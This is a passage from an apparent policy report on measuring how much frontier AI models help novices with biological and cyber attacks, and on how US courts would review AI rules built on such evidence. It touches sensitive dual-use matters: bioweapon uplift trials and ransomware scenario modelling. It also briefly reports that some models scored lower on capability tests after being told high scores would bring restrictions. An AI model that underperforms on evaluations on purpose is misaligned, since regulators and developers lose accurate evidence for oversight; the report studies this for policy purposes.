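Suppose models really doubled the completion rate in Hong and colleagues' trial, from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 76 people in each group. Random variation in the difference between the groups, measured by its standard error, would be about:

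*√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 76] ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points*

The true difference of 6.6 points is only 1.37 standard errors, and a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. Under the normal approximation, the trial would detect a real doubling only about 28% of the time.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement and requires a difference of just 1.645 standard errors. This raises the chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate to about 39%. They calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect. They would have needed roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

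The researchers had planned for 90% statistical power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the assisted group would finish. That is roughly a doubling, but it would add almost 22 successes per hundred people, whereas doubling the internet group's actual rate would add fewer than seven. They expected about 14 people to finish without models and 31 with them, but only five and four did. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed were also too optimistic.

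For the core sequence, the trial's 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without them, but a tripling is unlikely. To show that a model is acceptably safe, a regulator would have to set the largest tolerable uplift in advance and require a trial precise enough to rule out anything larger. This trial would not be precise enough if the limit were a doubling.

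In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task on modifying bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. The researchers argue that people vary too much for significance tests, and that studies should instead record in detail where participants get stuck and how the model helps.

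Such records can help explain how uplift works, and Hong and colleagues learned a lot from theirs, but a regulator can't use them to determine how large the uplift is. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that any uplift is visible. The larger trial shows the danger of this approach. If the task is also too hard for the assisted group, there is almost nothing to compare.

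### Larger gains at the computer

Novices gained much more from models on tasks that did not involve a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio.

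On virology troubleshooting questions, novices using AI models averaged 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices with only the internet. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. Only ten people answered the written questions, and each answered many, so it is harder to know how well the result would hold for others.

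The uplift disappeared on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem for which everyone received the scientific paper describing the central method. The group without models scored 58.2%, slightly above the 53.4% of the group with them. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed most of the searching that a model would have helped with. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, which makes the result less reliable. If their explanation is right, giving the comparison group one good document can help it as much as access to several frontier models would.

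Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's uplift is real but mainly affects digital tasks, and that hands-on skill is still a substantial barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND. They use examples of what models can explain to argue that current models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. Their examples are evidence that models can give such guidance, but Hong and colleagues' trial is better evidence of whether novices can follow it, and in 2025 most of them could not.

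### People, projects and models outside the trials

Novices are the easiest participants to recruit, but they may not gain the most from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology could benefit more, because they ask more precise questions and can spot bad answers. A well-equipped group might gain little in relative terms and still add more risk. For example, if a model raised a skilled team's chance of success from 40% to 50%, it would add ten percentage points, while doubling a novice's chance from 1% to 2% would add one. None of these trials measured how much models help an experienced team in a laboratory.

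The laboratory trial was also much shorter and simpler than a real project. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one process. A real attacker would face those obstacles, but could also spend years on the work, hire help or buy better tools. If robots did the manual work, a large uplift on computer tasks could also become an uplift in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote scripts that successfully directed a robot to assemble DNA.

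The models have also changed since Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025. They published it in February 2026 and warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The leading model of early 2025 scored 43.8% on SecureBio's virology questions, about 12 points below Astra. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Repeating the 2025 tasks with newer models would be more informative than designing new tasks, because the first trial's participants could serve as baselines for both web search and older models.

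## Risk models and expert estimates

A trial can show that an AI model doubles a novice's chance of success, but a regulator also needs to know how many people would try, how often, and how much damage each success would do. A risk model combines these quantities. The analyst describes a path from the AI model's abilities to a harm, estimates a number for each part, and multiplies the numbers to get the expected harm per year. Nuclear and aviation engineers have worked this way for decades. Touzet and colleagues note that developers who sign the EU's code of practice are now asked to model systemic risks.

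The most detailed public attempt to quantify the risks of AI misuse comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 it published two papers by overlapping teams. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a general six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

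### SaferAI's six steps, followed through one scenario

The first step is to select scenarios. Every cyberattack has an attacker, a target and a method, and SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations of the three. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past. They dropped combinations that were unrealistic or similar to others, and those where they expected AI to make little difference. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to a state stealing weapons designs. Because the selection favours known kinds of attack, it would miss a new kind that only AI makes possible.

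In the second step, they modeled each scenario using four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. To estimate the chance of success, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every tactic in the model succeeds, so they multiplied the tactics' chances of success to get the chance for the whole attack.

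The third step is to set a baseline, the harm expected without useful AI. In one scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. There is no published count of such gangs, so Murray and colleagues started with an estimate of 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services and assumed that about 200 of them were ten-person groups. They then kept only the share of groups that target companies of this size, use both data theft and encryption for extortion, and get in through software flaws. This left about ten gangs, with a plausible range from one to 40.

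For the number of attempts, they calculated 150 a year from the gang's staffing, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the income a gang would need. They settled on 200. The chances for the nine tactics that could fail range from 50% to 90% and multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery and not for the ransom. The baseline is therefore:

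*10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year*

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. After reviewing two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, the team chose Cybench, which has 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes in which companies pay people to find them. A benchmark is sometimes a poor match for the factor it is used to predict. The team used Cybench to predict how AI would change ransom payments, partly because some of its problems involve cryptography, but admitted that payments might have little to do with either benchmark.

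The fifth step is to estimate uplift by asking experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The sixth is to combine their answers into a distribution of annual harm.

### How the experts answer, and how a computer combines their answers

SaferAI based the fifth step on the Delphi method, in which a panel of specialists answers the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, the panel members see one another's answers and reasons, usually without names, and can revise their own. This lets them learn from one another without simply deferring to the most senior person. SaferAI used a version called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate:

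1. Each expert studies the background material and makes private estimates.
2. The panel meets to discuss the estimates, with experienced forecasters leading the discussion.
3. Each expert makes a second set of private estimates.
4. Analysts combine the second set.

For every quantity, the experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value falls within that range. Earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level.

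Expert estimates take a lot of work to collect. The ransomware scenario has ten factors to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert gives 50 answers per round. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

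The team combined the answers with Monte Carlo simulation. The computer fits a probability curve to each answer. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. After 100,000 repetitions, the products show how likely different levels of harm are, given what the experts believe.

Multiplying the best guesses would be simpler but would hide the uncertainty. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each of four factors lies within a factor of three of its best guess, and each follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't fall below zero. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the 90% range for the product extends a factor of nine in each direction from the median. It would extend a factor of 81 if every error went the same way. Even with independent errors, the average harm is about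 2.4 times the median, because a few very bad outcomes raise it.

### An example with one uncertain input

These numbers are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $36 million |

AI adds $26 million a year. Now suppose that the experts aren't sure about the 4% and think it could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. With every other number unchanged:

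| Chance of success with AI | Expected annual harm | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9 million | −$1 million |
| 4% | $36 million | $26 million |
| 10% | $90 million | $80 million |

Changing one uncertain input can change the estimate from AI slightly reducing harm to AI making harm nine times as large. The added harm is also more sensitive to such changes than the total. Raising the chance of success from 4% to 10% multiplies the total by 2.5 but the added harm by about three, because the analyst subtracts the same baseline in both cases.

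A regulator can use the same calculation to decide what to study next. If a trial narrowed the estimated chance of success to between 3% and 5%, the added harm would be between $17 million and $35 million, which is much easier to compare with the cost of a rule.

### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. Expected harm rose further when Murray and colleagues assumed a model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. Models have since improved a great deal, and the first to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack appeared about six months later.

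Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a state. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI makes espionage less harmful.

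For the small-company ransomware scenario, humans and simulated experts gave probabilities that differed by less than 6% on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, these gaps compound, and the humans' estimate of the total increase was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. In the simulations based on the humans' estimates, the average harm was higher than the harm in at least three-quarters of outcomes because a minority of very bad outcomes raised it.

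With the AI of October 2025, even the simulated experts' narrower estimates of annual harm from this kind of ransomware range from about $9 million to $1.75 billion (the 5th and 95th percentiles), a factor of almost 200. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers can get past a model's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt, which probably makes the estimates too high. They also think their method handles rare, extreme losses badly, which could make the estimates too low.

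These results are also hard to use under the California or New York statute, where the threshold is $1 billion for a single incident. The baseline consists of 128 successful attacks a year that cost under $1 million each, so none would come near that threshold. SaferAI modelled an attack on a large power company, which could cross it, but the estimates of uplift for that scenario came only from simulated experts.

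### Two estimates for biology

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked them to estimate the final risk directly. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

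This fivefold increase does not isolate the effect of those capabilities. If models match top virologists by 2028, the year the survey asked about, AI will probably have advanced quickly in other ways too, and some of the experts may have included that wider progress in their answers.

The panel also considered safeguards in two scenarios from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which AI enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. In both scenarios, forecasts returned close to the baseline if two safeguards were in place together: frontier models were closed and protected against jailbreaks, and major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. This supports regulating both the models and the suppliers. But the panel forecast that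 the safeguards would work without testing them, and the first is hard to achieve while open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, started from the results of tests on people and worked towards a number of deaths. The method in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert estimates and reference classes, which are groups of similar events whose frequency is better known. It begins with two hypothetical findings:

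- AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points.
- AI also produces a significant result in a study of attack planning.

The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages, according to GovAI's report. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work for GovAI and gave similar median estimates, though everyone was highly uncertain.

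A 0.5-percentage-point increase in the chance of an epidemic adds 10,000 expected deaths if the average epidemic kills about two million people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the probability rises by 1.2 percentage points, but this adds only 1,200 expected deaths a year if every epidemic is the minimum size of 100,000 deaths. The true figure would be higher because some epidemics would exceed the minimum. Two analysts could therefore agree on how much AI raises the chance of an epidemic and still disagree about expected deaths by a factor of ten or more, because they assume epidemics of different sizes.

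Hong and colleagues' inconclusive laboratory trial is also useful under GovAI's method. Success rates in both groups were so low that a rise of ten percentage points is unlikely, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about six or seven points. The trial's tasks weren't identical to making influenza, but the models of mid-2025 probably did not meet GovAI's first condition.

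### Why cyber estimates have more to lean on

Cyberattacks happen every day, and victims report some of their losses. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global harm from cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and on worldwide security spending. In 2024, the FBI received complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. Cyber data are imprecise, but analysts can still use them to reject some models.

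Murray and colleagues ran such a check on their ransomware baseline, which implies about $20 million a year in ransom payments to the ten gangs. Scaled up to all the criminals they believed were in the business, this comes to about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. The check assumes that every criminal earns about the same, but it would probably have revealed a tenfold error.

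Loss data can test a risk model's estimate of total damage, but not its separate estimates of how many attacks are attempted and how often they succeed. A gang that makes 100 attempts with a 12.8% chance of success does the same damage, on average, as one that makes 200 attempts with a 6.4% chance. Criminals don't publish their failures, so the records can't show which pair of estimates is right. The difference matters for AI because a model that lets criminals make more attempts calls for different defences from one that makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

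Future losses can also be used to test a risk model. If a model predicted a tenfold rise and yearly losses stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against it, as Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper. A smaller predicted rise would be harder to test, because ransom payments can double or halve from one year to the next without any change in AI.

Almost nothing comparable exists for biology. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried and failed to kill large numbers of people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Analysts can learn from such cases how often people try and why they fail. But anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so analysts can learn little from these cases about how likely an attack is to start an epidemic.

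Fifty years without an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would rule out only rates above about 6% a year, at 95% confidence, which is ten times GovAI's higher estimate. Forecasters of biological attacks can therefore be wrong for a whole career without finding out, while forecasters of ransomware losses get feedback every year.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

Averaging expert estimates reduces the errors that experts make independently, but not the errors they all share. With nine experts, the independent part of the error shrinks to about a third.

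The biological panels have made shared errors of this kind. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the experts and forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted that these capabilities would not arrive until at least 2030. Research with SecureBio indicated that some of the capabilities already existed. By the panel's own reasoning, the risk may therefore already have been rising from 0.3% towards 1.5% when the survey came out.

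They erred in the other direction when they predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports median forecasts that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5% and 7%. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, came closer than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. This is a good reason to include superforecasters on panels, although the evidence comes from only one trial.

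After seeing the results, most participants lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly. The small change may be reasonable, since the models of 2028 will be much better than those in the trial. It could also mean that their forecasts never depended much on how well novices do in a laboratory, in which case better trials would do little to improve the forecasts.

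SaferAI replies that there is no good alternative, because no data directly link a benchmark score to the number of successful attacks, and controlled trials are expensive, impractical for state espionage, and limited to models that already exist. Murray and colleagues add that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement, and that using several experts and a structured procedure limits individual bias. This is a convincing case for asking experts, but nuclear engineers also have decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail.

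Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline before sending it to a reviewer. He objected to all three, so he was clearly reading the numbers critically. But the test covers only mistakes that a specialist can recognise, and an assumption shared by the whole field would not look like a mistake to him.

Small panels are also vulnerable to individual lapses. One of SaferAI's nine experts gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

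### Language models in place of experts

Five invented experts played by one language model share the same training data and habits of reasoning, so their agreement adds little to what one of them would have shown. In SaferAI's study, they disagreed less than the humans did, and a second round of estimates did not improve their answers. They sometimes estimated less harm from a model that could solve harder tasks, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones too.

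Murray and colleagues reply with several checks. The simulated experts could tell easy benchmark tasks from hard ones, responded sensibly when the attacker or the defences became stronger, and followed the same trend as one of two groups of human experts. Switching between two benchmarks that measured similar abilities changed the estimates of uplift by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These checks suggest that the estimates are coherent, but none compared them with real attacks, so they could still be wrong.

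Their more practical argument is that a language model only has to match human forecasters to be useful, because it can produce thousands of estimates that no panel would have time for. That is a good reason to use one to find out which factors matter most and deserve a human panel's attention. In a rulemaking record, an official should describe such an estimate as one language model's judgement, checked by one person, not as a panel's view.

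### What a single figure leaves out

A regulator who sees only the median of a panel's estimates can't tell how much the experts disagreed. In an invented example, one panel of five puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1.5%, 5% and 20%, and another puts it at 1.4%, 1.5%, 1.5%, 1.5% and 1.6%. Both medians are 1.5%, but the first panel's average is 5.3% and its highest estimate is 2,000 times its lowest.

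Murray and colleagues argue that giving numbers makes disagreement easier to see. Two experts who both say that AI "significantly" increases a risk may mean very different things, and they would discover this only by giving figures. In the ransomware study, the human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success. Their differences about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A discussion in words might not have revealed where the panel was divided. This is a good reason to publish the full set of estimates, but it doesn't justify publishing only the median.

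The choice of figure becomes a legal question if regulators set limits on risk, as they already do in aviation. Murray and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues outline a similar system for AI, in which developers would have to model their risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with a limit set in advance.

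If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for the ransomware scenario, the AI of October 2025 would pass on the simulated experts' most likely value (about $103 million) but fail on their 95th percentile ($1.75 billion). The regulator would have to specify which figure counts before seeing any results, because otherwise the developer and its critics could each pick the one that suits them.

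## How US courts review a federal rule built on thin evidence

A federal agency that bases a rule on estimates like these may have to defend them in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, people whom a rule harms can ask judges to set it aside as arbitrary or capricious. The judges check the agency's reasoning against the rulemaking record, but they don't assess the risk themselves or decide whether the rule is wise. Under a principle from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't save a badly explained rule by offering better reasons later.

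### Reasons that fit the record

The leading case on this kind of review is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal officials had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which fasten without any action by the passenger. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly belts that people could easily detach. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the requirement. It reasoned that so many people would detach the belts that it could not predict a significant safety benefit.

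The Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were useless, the agency should have considered requiring airbags, which its own standard already allowed. Five justices also faulted the agency's prediction about belts. Belt use had more than doubled in cars that already had automatic belts. The agency could decide that this increase would not carry over to other drivers, but it had to explain why. The other four justices found its explanation adequate, so judges who apply the same test to an uncertain forecast can disagree.

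Under *State Farm*, a rule fails if the agency did any of the following:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence;
- reached a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

The justices accepted that data often don't settle a question, but they wrote that an agency can't justify a decision just by reciting "substantial uncertainty". It still has to explain its choice. If an AI regulator relied on a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, the regulator would therefore have to explain why that doubt justified the particular duty in the rule.

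### Predictions and missing data

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the same court had reviewed a nuclear rule much less strictly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could check this assumption because no permanent storage site existed. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the justices upheld it without dissent, writing that a court must generally be at its most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

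The Commission earned some of this deference by openly discussing the uncertainty, using the assumption for a limited purpose, and overestimating other releases to compensate. An AI agency that hid how wide its experts' estimates were would have a weaker claim to deference. The decision also protects agencies that conclude a risk is low. A regulator that predicted frontier models would add little to the danger of biological attacks could rely on *Baltimore Gas* as easily as one that predicted the opposite.

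In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a rule change backed by very little data. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on media ownership and predicted that this would probably not reduce ownership by women and minorities, though its figures on past ownership were poor. A lower court had sent the change back for better evidence. The justices acknowledged that the data were far from perfect but held that the APA does not generally require an agency to carry out its own studies. The Commission had asked the public for evidence, considered what it received, and made a reasonable prediction.

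Under *Prometheus*, an AI agency would not have to repeat the 2025 laboratory trial with newer models before it could act, which matters because good studies are slow and expensive. But the Commission had little evidence against its prediction, while an AI agency would have to address a trial in which novices with models did no better on the main outcome than novices without them.

### What the statute makes the agency find

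Congress can require an agency to give more than a reasonable explanation for a rule. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from workers who had breathed far more than ten parts per million. OSHA assumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe and set the lowest limit that industry could meet.

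The Supreme Court set the limit aside in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision. Four justices read the statute to require OSHA to find that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. A fifth voted against OSHA on constitutional grounds. The four wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might be.

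The justices did not demand scientific certainty, and they let OSHA use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA adopted the same limit again in 1987, this time with a quantitative risk assessment. If an agency took seven years to fix an AI rule, the rule would apply to very different models from those the agency had originally studied.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules, reached a different result under a different statute in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. No single study proved that lead from exhaust fumes was harming people, but theory, laboratory results and surveys of lead in people's blood all suggested that it was. The judges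 upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that danger means a risk of harm, so Congress had allowed the agency to act before anyone proved the harm.

The judges also treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" could justify regulation. This approach suits catastrophic risk much better than the examples in the Benzene decision, which concern one person's chance of dying. GovAI's hypothetical method for bioterrorism gives about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Spread over eight billion people and a 45-year working life, that is a risk of about one in 18,000 per person, well below the Benzene decision's one-in-a-thousand example, although the total number of deaths is enormous. If a statute required "significant risk" without defining it, lawyers could argue for years about whether to measure the risk per person or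 for the whole population.

### Who interprets the statute

Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if the agency has held it consistently.

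*Loper Bright* left review of facts and policy much as it was, because the majority wrote that the APA still requires judges to defer to agencies on both. If an agency had the power to regulate models that "endanger" the public, a judge would decide without deference whether that word covers a small chance of a huge loss. If it does, the judge would defer to the agency's reasonable estimate of that chance for a given model. Congress can also give an agency discretion openly, for example by letting it adopt "appropriate" thresholds, and judges then mainly check that the agency stayed within that discretion.

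The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied it to a rule on power plants in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), and a decision to stop the release of frontier models would probably qualify. Together with *Loper Bright*, the doctrine makes old, generally worded statutes a risky basis for a strict AI rule, even if the evidence for the rule is strong.

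### Two AI rules on the same record

Suppose Congress let an agency issue rules "reasonably necessary" to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier models. At the end of 2026 the agency compiles a record from evaluations, trials, expert surveys and incidents of the past three years, and uses it to support two rules. The first requires developers to report the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities before they release a model. The second bans the release of any model that scores above a fixed level on those tests.

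| Finding | Reporting duty | Ban on release | Support in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have dangerous capabilities | Reasonable concern | Must hold for the models the ban covers | Strong for cyber tasks and written biology problems |
| Developers know things that officials don't | Essential | Helpful | Strong |
| The capability would add significant harm | Usually only plausible | Essential | Moderate for cyber, weak for biology |
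| The threshold is in a sensible place | Rough line is enough | Needs a close explanation | Weak |
| The rule would help | Officials would use the reports | Attackers could not easily get equivalent help elsewhere | Mixed for reporting, weak for the ban |

The reporting duty depends mainly on the claim that developers hold information the government needs, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for that claim. The case for the duty is weakest on how officials would use the reports, because companies test differently and an agency without enough specialists could not interpret the results. Opponents would also argue that the leading developers already give a federal testing centre access to their models voluntarily. Because this is an obvious alternative, the agency would have to explain why it isn't enough. It could reply that voluntary agreements don't cover every developer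 and that companies can withdraw from them.

The agency would probably win that argument. But if the statute required a finding of significant risk for every rule, even a reporting duty would need one, and the reports might be the only way to get the evidence for that finding. Congress can avoid this problem by giving the agency a separate power to collect information.

The ban is much harder to defend. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would be the opponents' best evidence on biology. The agency could answer that the trial was small and used older models. But an inconclusive trial isn't evidence of danger, and under a statute like the one in the Benzene decision, the agency has the burden of proof. Under a precautionary statute, the agency could combine high test scores, the larger gains that novices made at the computer, and experts' estimates, as the Environmental Protection Agency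 did with its studies of lead.

Even a sympathetic court would ask why the agency chose that test score. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored above or below the threshold depending on how the testers counted refusals and partial answers. Under a ban, whether the company could sell its product would depend on that scoring method. Judges usually let an agency pick a number from a reasonable range, but the agency has to show where the range comes from.

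The agency would also face a version of the detachable-belt problem, because the ban may only delay the harm if attackers can get similar help from an open-weight model within months. A delay could still help a great deal in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to repair software flaws, but it is less clear how they would use a few extra months against a pathogen. The agency would have to consider letting developers release a model with strong safeguards, or to selected customers first, because these options are as obvious here as airbags were in *State Farm*.

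A ban would also make the evidence behind it less reliable. Developers would have a reason to test less thoroughly if a high score could block a release, and some models have scored lower after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. The agency would need independent testing or another way to address this. A reporting duty creates much less of this temptation because a high score does not stop the release.

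Secret evidence could weaken either rule. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit objected to rules based on important data that only the agency knows, because the public can't comment on data it hasn't seen. Judges can read classified results in private, but they would have no outside experts to point out mistakes. An agency that used the classified cyber benchmark to justify a ban would therefore need to publish enough of the method for others to criticise it.

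On this record, the reporting duty would probably survive if the agency had clear power to collect the information. The ban would need a detailed explanation from the agency and a precautionary statute that plainly authorised it. Its best chance of surviving would be in cybersecurity.

### Routes around review

The government does not always have to meet these tests. Under the APA, agencies can skip notice and comment for a military or foreign affairs function, or when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. A court can usually still review the resulting rule. Review is narrower where Congress has left a decision so completely to an official that judges have no standard to apply. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the APA did not let judges review the CIA director's decision to dismiss an employee, although the employee could still bring constitutional claims.

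The **Defense Production Act**, on which Commerce based its 2024 reporting proposal, exempts regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures but not from its provisions on judicial review. The act separately requires a comment period of at least 30 days, which officials can waive in urgent circumstances. The government's main advantage is the act's broad wording, since section 705 lets the president obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. Bullock quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who called this authority clear and strong. When a president acts personally, the APA does not apply, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency.

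The **Export Control Reform Act** of 2018 goes further by exempting most of what Commerce does under it from both the APA's rulemaking procedures and its provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires*, meaning plainly outside its legal powers. *Ultra vires* claims rarely succeed, and in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game. A Chinese textile company brought such a claim after Commerce restricted exports to it over forced labour in Xinjiang, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the restriction in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022).

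Officials can also ask a company to act instead of ordering it to. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). When a company agrees, there is usually no final agency action for a customer or competitor to challenge, and the government doesn't have to compile a record.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

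The Commerce Department used export-control law against two frontier models in June 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. News reports and law firms give conflicting dates for what followed, but the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) agree with those of the letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick:

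- **June 9:** Anthropic released both models.
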